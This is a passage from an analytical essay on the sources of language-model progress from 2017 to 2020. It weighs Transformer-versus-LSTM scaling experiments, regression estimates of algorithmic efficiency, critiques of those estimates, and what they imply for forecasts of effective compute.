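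Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their lines to historical levels of compute and estimated that the Transformer was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at the compute typical of 2017, and 352 times at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023. For the second estimate, they assumed that developers followed Kaplan's advice on model size. Using Chinchilla's corrected split of compute between model size and training data multiplies it by another 3.7, to about 1,300. Taken literally, the 352-fold estimate means that an LSTM would need about 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 15 times GPT-3's compute, to match a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a small fraction of GPT-3's compute.

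For the later changes to the Transformer, the difference between 0.093 and 0.089 is so small that the modern network's gain would rise only from 1.33 to about 2 at the 2023 level. Replacing the LSTM changed the slope, while later changes to the block mostly shifted the line by a small constant factor, which fits the complementarity objection well.

### How far can these lines reach?

The experiments are tiny. The largest LSTM, with vectors of length 384, has 20.5 million parameters, but 19.3 million of them are in the matrix for GPT-2's vocabulary, which leaves only about 1.2 million for the recurrent layer. The largest Transformer has about 16 million outside its vocabulary matrix, because Gundlach and colleagues added layers to the Transformer as they enlarged it but kept the LSTM at one. They also tried a two-layer LSTM and got worse results at every size, with a shallower scaling slope,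 though other ways of enlarging an LSTM might have worked better.

By the rule of thumb C ≈ 6ND, the largest LSTM run used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the LSTM's line is fitted to runs spanning roughly one order of magnitude of compute. According to the fit, an LSTM reaches a loss of 4.4 only at around 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so even the 29-fold gap is partly an extrapolation. Epoch AI accepts that some architectures scale better than others but criticized an earlier version of the study for "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude. Extending the LSTM's line until it matches the Transformer at 2023 compute requires extrapolating even further, across more than seven orders of magnitude.

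Over such distances, small errors in the slope lead to large errors in the estimate. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the Transformer's and the LSTM's exponents by 25 percent in either direction, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its measured value. Their estimate of the total gain from all the improvements they considered, originally 3,360-fold, then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction still accounted for most of the gain in every case. I therefore trust the direction of the result far more than the figure of 352.

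Tuning is another weakness. The team searched for good learning rates at 11 sizes for each kind of network, which is more careful than many comparisons, but it left most other settings alone. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and far less time on LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues note that SGD was thought to train Transformers much worse than Adam until a later study found settings that nearly closed the gap.

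The LSTM's inherited recipe cuts off the gradient after 32 tokens, a common way to save memory. This may have hurt the LSTM in particular, because it could not directly learn connections over longer distances. But the short sequences probably helped it. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs fall behind on later tokens, and a text of 128 tokens has few of those. The gap might have been larger with GPT-3's context of 2,048 tokens.

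Earlier research does not settle whether architecture changes the scaling exponent. Gundlach and colleagues cite two studies, one of them on translation, that found little difference between architectures, and a third, on speech, that found Transformers scaled more steeply than LSTMs. Their own Transformer exponent is close to those other groups have measured. Their LSTM result most needs checking, but they found very little literature on how LSTMs scale.

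Some readers of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay that relies heavily on this study, objected that the researchers had tested only about six of the field's more than 40 innovations. One of the study's authors replied that it covers 2012 to 2023 and deliberately leaves out newer innovations, such as the Muon optimizer. The objection matters little for the years up to GPT-3, since most of the missing innovations came later.

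### Progress compared with what?

If an advantage grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on which model the comparison starts from. That choice can matter a great deal even without scaling laws. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) calculated that the Transformer needed 61 times less compute to match Seq2Seq, a recurrent translation system from 2014, but only 9 times less to match GNMT, a translation system about a year older than the Transformer.

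Both figures describe the same Transformer paper. The figure of 61 covers three years of improvements, including those other researchers made to recurrent systems. The two savings are for different levels of quality, so we can't divide one by the other to find how much recurrent networks had improved.

Hernandez and Brown, who both worked at OpenAI, also pointed out that a saving in compute can be observed only for results the older system achieved. When a new system does something for the first time, the saving may be far larger, but nobody has scaled up the old system to match it. They guessed that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing program, to the level of AlphaGo could have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. The same problem applies to GPT-3, because no LSTM has reached its level.

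*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a simple example of how this can create the appearance of progress. Suppose the field switches from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then only builds larger ones until 2025. If the Transformer's advantage is ten times as large at 2025 compute as at 2018 compute, anyone who measures against LSTMs will find a further tenfold gain in algorithms over those seven years, even though the algorithms stayed the same.

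Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. A series of such models, each trained with more compute than the last, improves by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays twofold, so its improvement rate relative to them is zero. The combined gain from the innovations they studied also depends on compute, rising from about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP to 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

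The claim that "algorithms improved a lot after 2017" can be true relative to an LSTM and nearly false relative to the 2017 Transformer. For the years up to GPT-3, the comparison with an LSTM measures how much OpenAI gained from the Transformer, and the comparison with the 2017 Transformer measures how much it gained from its own changes to the network. According to MIT CSAIL's summary, an analysis of historical models by Ho and colleagues equates the Transformer's efficiency gain with almost two years of algorithmic progress, which treats the gain as a single step rather than a growing one.

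### Recurrent networks that train in parallel

A better recurrent network than the LSTM might have scaled well, so the LSTM's failings do not prove that attention was necessary. Gundlach and colleagues left newer LSTM variants such as xLSTM out of their comparison because they wanted a pre-Transformer baseline.

Most of the newer designs change the update rule so that the network no longer has to work through the text in order. A simple version is:

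hₜ = aₜ × hₜ₋₁ + bₜ

The crucial difference from an LSTM is that aₜ and bₜ depend only on the layer's input at token t, and not on the network's previous output. The program can therefore calculate all of them at once. It can also combine two updates into one:

h₂ = (a₂ × a₁) × h₀ + (a₂ × b₁ + b₂)

Two neighbouring updates combine into one of the same form, so a computer can merge updates into pairs, then pairs into groups of four, and so on. For a text of 1,024 tokens, this takes about 10 rounds instead of 1,024 steps. An LSTM can't use this shortcut because its gates depend on the output of the previous step.

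Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, is built on this kind of update. They reported that a version with about 3 billion parameters matched Transformers twice its size. In 2024, a group led by Sepp Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's inventors, introduced xLSTM, part of which removes the same dependence on previous output. These networks still compress the earlier text into a fixed-size memory, which makes it harder to retrieve an exact name or number from far back, so several later models combine recurrent layers with a smaller number of attention layers.

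Mamba's results are good evidence that a network without attention can compete with Transformers at a few billion parameters, more than GPT-2 had. They are weaker evidence for networks of GPT-3's size. They also don't show that OpenAI could have managed without the Transformer in 2018, because the newer designs came years later and drew on what researchers had learned from training Transformers. The alternatives available were worse. LSTMs scaled poorly in Gundlach and colleagues' tests, and lightweight convolutions almost stopped improving at larger sizes in Tay and colleagues' tests.

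### Would someone have found it anyway?

Scale also helps architecture, because more compute makes a better architecture easier to notice. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026. A good Transformer would then be 1,000 times as efficient as an LSTM, and even a badly built one might be 100 times as efficient, so it would stand out. The advantage is less obvious in small experiments. It was 7.9-fold at the lowest compute level that Gundlach and colleagues compared, and a careless implementation could have lost much of that.

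If that is right, then without Vaswani and colleagues' paper, developers would probably have arrived at the Transformer later, or at something like Mamba, rather than continuing to enlarge LSTMs. This assumes that someone would have tried the right design at sufficient scale, but companies might have been slower to pay for large training runs if LSTMs had given them a poorer return. No one knows how long the delay would have been.

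## What shares do statistical estimates give to scale and to algorithms?

The controlled experiments used networks far smaller than GPT-3. Statisticians can instead fit a formula to the models researchers have built, predicting each model's loss from its size, the amount of its training text and its date. They count any improvement associated with the date, after accounting for size and text, as algorithmic progress.

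*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of this kind. Most of the group worked at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends. They changed many of their numbers between the March 2024 preprint and the version presented at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, so comparing the two gives some idea of how firm the results are.

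### Fitting a formula to 231 models

Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and tested 25 of them themselves. The analysis needed each model's publication date, number of parameters, size of training text, and perplexity on one of three standard tests, and they had all of these for 231 models. The tests were WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank. In the main analysis they used at most three models per paper, which excluded about 50 more.

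They started from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for the loss but dropped its constant, because their data could not pin it down. Then they assumed that better methods make every parameter and every token count for more as time passes:

effective parameters = N × e^(a × t)
effective data = D × e^(b × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are rates of progress. If effective data is twice D, a model learns as much from its text as a model built with older methods would have learned from twice as much.

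Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of this formula. They tested each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. The version they preferred explained about 91 percent of the variation in the losses it had to predict. With the preprint's estimates, it is:

L = A / N^0.068 × e^(−0.004t) + B / D^0.040 × e^(−0.036t)

A and B differ between the three tests, but the exponents are the same for all of them.

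Doubling the text lowers the second term by 2.7 percent, and a year of progress lowers it by 3.5 percent, so about nine months of progress lowers it as much as doubling the text. Progress in the first term is much slower, and matching a doubling of parameters would take almost 12 years. Because compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the two rates add. Data contributes 1.30 doublings a year and parameters contribute 0.08, so effective compute doubles every 8.7 months.

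Ho and colleagues refitted the formula to 100 random resamples of their models and reported a median of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. In the conference version, they got 6.1 months from the same formula and 7.5 months from all their formulas together, with an interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months. That last interval means algorithms improve somewhere between 1.4-fold and more than 100-fold a year.

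### Splitting the credit with Shapley values

The formula predicts how much a later model should improve on an earlier one, but it doesn't directly give each factor's share of the improvement, because each factor's benefit depends on the state of the others. Ho and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. The method switches the factors on one at a time, records how much each one adds, and averages the results over every possible order.

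Suppose an old model has a perplexity of 40. Scaling it up would halve that to 20, and better algorithms would then lower it by a quarter, to 15.

| Order | Drop due to scale | Drop due to algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Scale first | 20 (from 40 to 20) | 5 (from 20 to 15) |
| Algorithms first | 15 (from 30 to 15) | 10 (from 40 to 30) |
| Average | 17.5 | 7.5 |

Scale receives 17.5 of the 25 points, or 70 percent, and algorithms receive 30 percent. Scale alone would have brought a drop of 20 points and algorithms alone a drop of 10. These add up to 30, which is 5 more than the two achieve together, so the method subtracts half of this overlap from each. If the two factors had reinforced each other, it would have split the extra gain equally. This is a fair rule for sharing credit, but it can't show whether one factor would have worked without the other.

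Ho and colleagues had four factors, which can be ordered in 24 ways. They divided up the improvement in perplexity that the formula predicts, not the improvement measured in tests.

### From a 2018 Transformer to GPT-3

For the step from an early Transformer language model to GPT-3, the preprint attributes 56.8 percent of the improvement to more parameters and 35.9 percent to more data. It attributes 0.8 percent to better parameter efficiency and 6.4 percent to better data efficiency. Scale therefore accounts for about 93 percent of the improvement and algorithms for about 7 percent.

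The table compares this with other pairs of models. The last column gives efficiency's share in the conference version, which omits parameter efficiency because it was almost always zero.

| From | To | Parameters | Data | Parameter efficiency | Data efficiency | Efficiency, conference version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 12.7% | 46.5% | 4.9% | 35.9% | 43.8% |
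| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 | 48.6% | 32.4% | 2.1% | 16.8% | 24.4% |
| LSTM (2016) | Transformer (2018) | 79.3% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 18.1% | 17.9% |
| LSTM (2016) | GPT-3 | 64.1% | 25.2% | 1.4% | 9.3% | 10.3% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 | 48.7% | 46.3% | 0.6% | 4.3% | 5.0% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-3 | 56.8% | 35.9% | 0.8% | 6.4% | 7.4% |

The fitted exponents explain why efficiency gets such a small share. The 2018 Transformer had 247 million parameters and GPT-3 had about 700 times as many, which shrinks the first term of the formula by 36 percent. GPT-3 had 3,000 to 5,000 times as much text, depending on whether we count the tokens it processed or the whole collection, which shrinks the second term by 27 to 29 percent. Only 20 months passed between the two papers, and in that time yearly progress in efficiency shrinks the first term by less than 1 percent and the second by 6 percent.

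The estimated share of progress due to algorithms is larger when the comparison starts earlier. It is 7 percent starting from the Transformer, 11 percent from the LSTM and 19 percent from the recurrent network of 2012. Ho and colleagues tested whether algorithmic progress changed speed around 2018 and found no slowdown. They think the share fell because compute began to grow faster.

Their summary attributes 60 to 95 percent of the gains to scale and 5 to 40 percent to algorithms. These ranges seem to show how much the answer varies between pairs of models, rather than margins of error, because they match the lowest and highest rows of the preprint's table. The shares themselves have no margins of error, and the conference version describes them as illustrative.

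### A separate estimate for the Transformer

The main formula has no term for architecture. Ho and colleagues estimated the Transformer's contribution by adding a factor that multiplies the loss of Transformers only. They fitted this version to 103 Transformers and 127 other models, most of them recurrent. Transformers had a 4.6 percent lower loss than other models of the same date with the same number of parameters and amount of training text.

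They then estimated that another kind of network would need 7.2 times as much compute to make up that difference, with a 95 percent interval of 3.3 to 45.7. In the conference version, the estimate was 9.6 times, with a 90 percent interval of 4.3 to 34.5. Most of their other formulas gave similar results, but a few gave much larger ones.

Converting loss to compute adds more uncertainty. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.05, a 4.6 percent lower loss would equal only a 2.6-fold increase in compute. Ho and colleagues' fitted curve is flatter, so the same improvement requires more compute.

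Ho and colleagues' method also leaves almost no room for the Transformer's advantage to grow with scale, because it assumes that the Transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage at every size. They estimate a 6.6-fold advantage at 10²² FLOP and a 7.2-fold advantage at 10²⁵ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues, who let the slopes differ between architectures, found a much larger advantage that grows with compute. Ho and colleagues also tried formulas with different slopes for Transformers and other networks. These predicted the held-out models about as well as the main formula, so their data can't show whether the advantage grows with scale. They acknowledge that 7.2 could be too low if the Transformer made it easier to use more compute effectively.

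### A baseline that already had the changes

The "Transformer (2018)" in the table is Baevski and Auli's language model from *Adaptive Input Representations for Neural Language Modeling*, not the 2017 translation system. It is the earliest decoder-only Transformer in the dataset, and it already used pre-norm. The row therefore starts after the move to decoder-only models, the largest structural change of the period, and after the move to pre-norm, the one change Karpathy singled out. The remaining changes to the network were small, so it would be surprising if they accounted for a large share.

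Baevski and Auli's model also makes the growth in data look larger than it was. They trained it on WikiText-103, which has about 100 million tokens, for 286,000 updates of about 65,000 tokens each. It therefore processed nearly 19 billion tokens, in more than 180 passes through the same text. Ho and colleagues count dataset size without repeats. By that measure GPT-3 had thousands of times as much data, but it processed only about 16 times as many tokens. When Ho and colleagues recalculated the doubling time with repeats included, they got medians between 3.5 and 9.2 months, but that check covers the rate of progress, not the shares.

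### Progress that depends only on the date

A smooth yearly trend can't isolate the effect of a single innovation. The row from the 2016 LSTM to the 2018 Transformer shows this best, because the architecture changed completely between the two models. The formula assigns 79 percent of the credit to parameters and 21 percent to efficiency. The split would be the same if the 2018 model had been another LSTM with the same size, amount of training text and publication date.

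The trend also includes gains from better training text. If a newer model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss, the formula counts this as data efficiency, whether the network learned faster or someone chose better documents. Ho and colleagues say their method can't distinguish the two. They cite an experiment with a copy of the 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, in which adding Wikipedia and other high-quality sources to a fixed amount of training text lowered its perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. The loss fell by 19 percent, four times the improvement they attribute to the Transformer. Much of this drop is probably because WikiText consists of Wikipedia articles, but the formula can't adjust for that.

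Changes in how researchers test a model can look like progress. When Baevski and Auli gave one of their trained models 480 tokens of earlier text before each passage it had to predict, its perplexity on WikiText-103 fell from 20.5 to 19.0. According to Ho and colleagues, a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10 percent, so this change in the test was equivalent to roughly eight months of algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues expect most such differences to be random noise, but longer contexts became more common over time, and they estimate that this alone could have lowered the loss by 10 to 60 percent as much as algorithmic progress did.

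The effects of scale and algorithms are also hard to separate because the two improved together. If nearly every newer model is also larger, a formula with fast algorithmic progress and small returns to scale can fit about as well as one with slow progress and large returns. In the preprint, neither of the two yearly rates was statistically significant on its own. When one estimate was high, the other was low, and only their combination was reliably positive. One of the paper's authors later wrote in an essay for Epoch AI that small changes to the fitting procedure could move most of the progress from data efficiency to parameter efficiency. The combined 7 percent is therefore more reliable than the split into 0.8 and 6.4.

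### Do better labs train bigger models?

The formula also assumes that every lab has equally good algorithms on any given date. In reality some labs have better methods than others, and they may decide how much to spend on a model after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, worked out how this would distort the estimate. Leaving parameters aside, the logarithm of the loss is:

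ln L = ln B − β × ln D − g × t − β × ε

Here β is the return to more text, g is the yearly progress, and ε is how far a lab's algorithms are ahead of the average for the date. The rate of algorithmic progress is g / β. Ho and colleagues could observe D and t but not ε, so their estimate of β includes any benefit from ε that is correlated with D.

If labs with better algorithms also train on more text, the estimated return to text is too high and the estimated rate of algorithmic progress is too low. Both errors reverse if those labs train on less text. Whitfill finds both cases plausible. A lab that is good at engineering may have both better algorithms and larger datasets, but better algorithms may also let a lab beat its competitors with less text.

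To see how large the error could be, Whitfill took the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' collection and simulated losses for them, setting the true rate of algorithmic improvement at 45 percent a year. The estimated rate was 16.5 percent when the correlation between text and quality was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much variation between labs Whitfill assumed.

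Some evidence suggests that Ho and colleagues overstated the rate of algorithmic progress. They estimated β at about 0.04, while experiments that hold the algorithm fixed put it at about 0.37. Taken at face value, this implies an overstatement of about ninefold, and scale's share of the credit would be even higher than 93 percent.

Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and a factor of nine is probably too much, because the experiments subtract a constant for the loss that no model can avoid. Ho and colleagues' formula doesn't, which makes its curve flatter. Kaplan and colleagues also left out the constant and found an exponent of 0.095 for text. They trained all the models themselves, so selection can't explain their low exponent. Ho and colleagues' exponent is too low by a factor of 2.4 compared with 0.095. They also tested a formula with a constant and got similar exponents, but the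 constant was zero for WikiText-103, so that test hardly differed from the original.

The later essay for Epoch AI calls Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". It keeps the central estimate of about threefold progress a year, but with newer data the interval is now 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

### A rough check with logarithms

We can check the 7 percent against the experiments described earlier, without a historical regression. Compute grew about 14,000-fold from the 2017 Transformer to GPT-3. If changes to the network made training 1.33 times as efficient, effective compute grew 14,000 × 1.33 ≈ 18,600-fold. In base-10 logarithms, this product becomes the sum 4.15 + 0.12 = 4.27, so changes to the network account for 0.12 / 4.27, or about 3 percent, of the growth on this scale.

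Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 1.33 is the combined gain from four later changes to the Transformer. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues tested new techniques on small GPT models of two sizes. They found a combined gain of up to 3.5 from techniques they classify as helping at any scale, including rotary encodings, layer normalization and FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention.

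| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Four later changes, from fitted curves (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.33 | 3% |
| Pre-norm alone, on BERT | 1.4 | 3% |
| Four later changes, from individual runs (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.7 | 9% |
| Techniques that help at any scale (Sanderson and colleagues) | 3.5 | 12% |
| Yearly trend over 35 months (Ho and colleagues) | 18 | 23% |

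The first four rows range from 3 to 12 percent, and Ho and colleagues' estimate of 7 percent falls within that range. The estimates agree less closely than they appear to, because Ho and colleagues measure shares of a fall in perplexity, while these rows measure shares of growth in effective compute. The third and fourth rows are probably too high for this period, since GPT-3 had neither rotary encodings nor FlashAttention. Even a 3 percent share can be useful, because the shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale, and a 1.33-fold gain reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss by a quarter.

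The last row fits less well. At one doubling every 8.4 months, algorithms would have improved 18-fold between June 2017 and May 2020, far more than any of the experiments found. On this scale, algorithms' share would be 23 percent, three times what the Shapley method gives for the step to GPT-3. The shares differ partly because the Shapley comparison covers only 20 months. The formula also assigns almost all the progress to effective data, and doubling data lowers the loss less than doubling parameters does.

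The experiments and the trend could both be right if better training text accounts for most of the difference between them. The experiments kept the text fixed, while the trend includes any improvement in it. Patel and Han found that text contributed more than model recipes in later years. Selection bias could also explain part of the difference.

The check leaves out the change from translation to continuing text, because the two tasks have no common loss. It also starts with the Transformer already in place. If we start instead from an LSTM trained with the same compute as the 2017 system, the Transformer's own gain counts as algorithmic. Ho and colleagues estimate that gain at 7.2-fold, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate it at 77-fold for 2017 compute. Combined with the factor of 1.33 for later changes, these estimates raise the algorithms' share from 3 percent to 19 percent and 33 percent,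 respectively.

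## What can a forecaster infer from this period?

Anyone forecasting AI progress needs to know what produced the gains of 2017 to 2020, because companies can plan chip purchases years ahead but can't plan when another architecture like the Transformer will be invented. Two essays from those years argued for relying on computing power, and both still influence forecasts.

### The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

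A month after GPT-2 came out, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods able to use more computation eventually beat methods designed around human knowledge. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding good results), found that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, building in human knowledge helped at first. Progress then levelled off while computation kept getting cheaper, and a simpler method based on search or learning took the lead. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game.

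Architecture can matter even if Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" is right. Sutton objected to building in human knowledge, and he noted that modern vision networks still use convolution. The Transformer has no built-in rules of grammar, so it is the kind of general method he recommended. He also says little about how to recognize such a method in advance. LSTMs are general learning methods too, but they seem to have scaled poorly.

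In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous writer Gwern drew a bolder conclusion from GPT-3. Under the "strong" scaling hypothesis, once researchers have an architecture that scales, they only need to train ever larger networks on varied data for more sophisticated behaviour to emerge. The "weak" hypothesis, which Gwern attributed to DeepMind, is that size helps, but researchers first have to find the right algorithm for each part of intelligence.

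Gwern's argument is about what a model must learn to keep lowering its loss, measured here in bits per character. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. Learning how common each letter is lowers this to about 5, and learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits the model's sentences start to make sense, while people score about 0.7. The remaining errors are rare but involve harder things, such as keeping track of who is alive in a story. Always choosing the right pronoun for a named person, instead of guessing, would lower a model's loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Small improvements late in training could therefore reflect large gains in ability.

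Gwern saw several ways scaling could fail. The world might not contain enough text, the networks might have to be impossibly large, or the architecture might stop benefiting from scale too early. GPT-3 was persuasive because its loss was still falling at the expected rate at 175 billion parameters. Gwern thought recurrent networks would probably have worked too, and that the Transformer mostly added efficiency. The later LSTM experiments don't refute that, but they suggest that making up for the lost efficiency would have been too expensive in 2020.

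Gwern mixed units in one calculation, which made the argument look weaker. Gwern wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, and that another thousandfold increase in compute would lower it to 1.24. But the 3.3 uses logarithms to base 2 and the 1.73 uses natural logarithms. In the same units, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so GPT-3 lowered it by only 25 percent, and the next step would lower it by 28 percent. If a 25 percent drop was enough to produce GPT-3's new abilities, the forecast step looks more impressive than Gwern realized. The comparison is rough because the two losses were measured on different text.

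### The case that scale would not be enough

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, had stated the opposing view three months before GPT-3. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he accepted that larger datasets and better architectures had value, but wrote that "a more fundamental rethink is required". He wanted to combine modern techniques with older AI research's concern for knowledge, internal models of the world, and reasoning.

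When GPT-3 appeared, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tested it for the same weaknesses. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague ran the 157 tests they list in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. In one, a thirsty person adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued the story by having the person die. In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), Marcus and Davis concluded that a hundred times more data had helped "only a bit". They argued that more data made the text more fluent, but that the model still learned only how words relate to each other. GPT-3 got the juice question right when they rephrased it as multiple choice, but they pointed out that a user can't know in advance which wording will work.

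The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) made a different criticism, calling GPT-3 "just a bigger GPT-2". The loss fell smoothly as the models grew, but scores on many tests did not improve as steadily. With examples in the prompt, most reading comprehension scores had nearly levelled off by 175 billion parameters, well below those of fine-tuned models. Some other tests were too noisy to show a trend, while others, including several translation tasks, were still improving. One reader replied that OpenAI had predicted in the GPT-2 paper that a larger model would do better, and had now confirmed it.

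### Which predictions came true?

About two years later, Scott Alexander tried many of the sceptics' prompts on a newer version of GPT-3 and reported in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* that it got most of them right. It succeeded on between five and seven of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and on four and a half of six that GPT-3 had failed, counting one answer as half right. Alexander stressed that this didn't prove Marcus wrong, because a system can stop making particular mistakes and still lack something important. The results also don't prove that increased size fixed the mistakes, since by then OpenAI was also training its models to follow instructions.

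Nostalgebraist expected that people would always prefer fine-tuning to prompting. Hundreds of millions of people now use language models by typing requests, but developers fine-tune those models first, so the forecast was wrong about users and partly right about developers. A later sceptical essay, *larger language models may disappoint you*, predicted that little would come of making models bigger and that they would remain relatively weak at abstract reasoning. This soon looked doubtful, since by May 2022 Gwern could point in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* to models that solved coding competition problems and a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

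Gwern was right that larger training runs would keep paying off, but wrong about several details:

- In 2020 Gwern favoured models with trillions of parameters. After Chinchilla, Gwern predicted that Google's PaLM would remain the largest dense Transformer, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token.
- Gwern thought that attention might become unnecessary at scale, because simple feed-forward networks would do as well. A later note concedes that they remain "distinctly inferior".
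- Gwern doubted that GPT-3 would start an arms race, and in 2022 expected the largest companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to release their models directly. ChatGPT changed their minds within a year.

The failed prediction about attention matters most here. So far, architectures have not all become equal at large scale, and a forecaster could believe in scale without expecting them to.

### Turning the past into a forecast

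Many forecasters combine scale and algorithms into effective compute. If physical training compute grows by a factor of c each year and efficiency by a factor of a, then after t years:

effective compute = starting compute × (c × a)ᵗ

Forecasters then need to estimate abilities from effective compute, because scaling laws predict only the loss. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, for example, projected scores on individual tests from the results of the eight GPT-3 models.

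The efficiency factor can move a forecast by years. Epoch AI gives the example of Ajeya Cotra's "bioanchors" model, which originally put the median arrival of human-level AI around 2050. That may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra assumed slower progress in software.

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute for notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency grows nearly threefold a year, so effective compute grows about 12-fold. Other combinations of the two growth rates also multiply to 12, but lead to very different forecasts if companies run short of chips, power or money. The last column shows the result if compute growth slows to 1.5-fold a year while efficiency improves as before.

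| Compute growth per year | Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute after four years | After four years, with slower compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8× | 1.5× | 20,700× | 26× |
| 4× | 3× | 20,700× | 410× |
| 2× | 6× | 20,700× | 6,600× |

All three forecasters would have described the past equally well, but after the slowdown, the one who mostly credits algorithms expects about 250 times as much growth as the one who mostly credits compute.

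### Does efficiency depend on time or on compute?

The table assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate whatever happens to compute. Gundlach and colleagues point out that many forecasts make this assumption, including the scenario *AI 2027*. Their results suggest instead that a few changes improve efficiency more as training runs grow. They extrapolate that the move to the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88 percent, on a logarithmic scale, of the efficiency gains by 2023 that they could explain. If they are right, slower growth in compute would also slow measured algorithmic progress.

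To see how much this matters, take the middle row and suppose that efficiency grows each year by

a = g × c^δ

Here g is the part that comes with time, from new ideas, and c^δ is the part that comes from applying existing ideas at a larger scale. If time explains everything, g is 3 and δ is 0. If compute explains everything, g is 1 and δ is 0.79, because 4^0.79 ≈ 3. When compute growth falls from 4-fold to 1.5-fold, the forecasts separate:

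| What drives the threefold gain | New efficiency gain per year | Effective compute after four years |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 3.0× | 410× |
| Half time, half compute | 2.0× | 87× |
| Compute alone | 1.4× | 18× |

The middle case may be closest to the truth. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant. Similarly, Gundlach and colleagues calculated that growing compute alone would increase the Transformer's lead over the LSTM by about 63 percent a year, which on a logarithmic scale is just under half of Ho and colleagues' yearly rate of algorithmic progress. Both figures are uncertain, because the first is a guess and the second depends on a long extrapolation from tiny models.

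Some evidence also contradicts the extreme view that compute explains everything. Epoch AI notes that models improved in the year before its review without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily.

A forecaster who adopts the compute-driven reading risks counting the same gain twice. A scaling law for Transformers already includes the benefit of making them larger. Multiplying its prediction by an efficiency trend that includes the Transformer's growing lead over LSTMs counts part of that benefit again. The efficiency figure should measure improvement over the model the forecast starts from.

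It also means that developers progress at different rates. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain they expect from better hardware. Companies with the largest training runs gained by a factor of thousands.

The difference matters even more for forecasts in which AI systems take over AI research. These often use a number r, where doubling cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2ʳ. If r is above 1, progress can speed itself up, because each improvement adds more research ability than the next one requires. If progress would be half as fast without growing compute, r would be half as large. An estimate of 1.5 would become 0.75, and the predicted acceleration would not last.

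### How well do we know the yearly rate?

Epoch AI's best guess is that improvements in algorithms and data together make training about 10 times as efficient each year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50 times. Over five years, the best guess compounds to a 100,000-fold gain, and the interval runs from 32-fold to over 300 million-fold. The studies it reviewed mostly have central estimates between 3 and 20 times a year, and their error bars run from about 1.1 to 300 times.

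The range is wide partly because some studies compare the compute used by models with similar scores, and with few models, a coincidence of timing can produce absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the compute. Taken as a trend, that would be a fivefold gain every month, or more than 200 million-fold a year. Other studies fit a formula to many models, but their results depend on the formula chosen.

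Epoch AI also doubts that better algorithms explain its figure. If efficiency grew tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two networks don't look different enough to explain such a gap. Epoch AI's review suggests that better data and gains that depend on scale make up much of the difference.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is more sceptical. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, published in February 2026, Byrnes examined three well-known estimates that seem to agree, with the required compute or cost halving every six to eight months:

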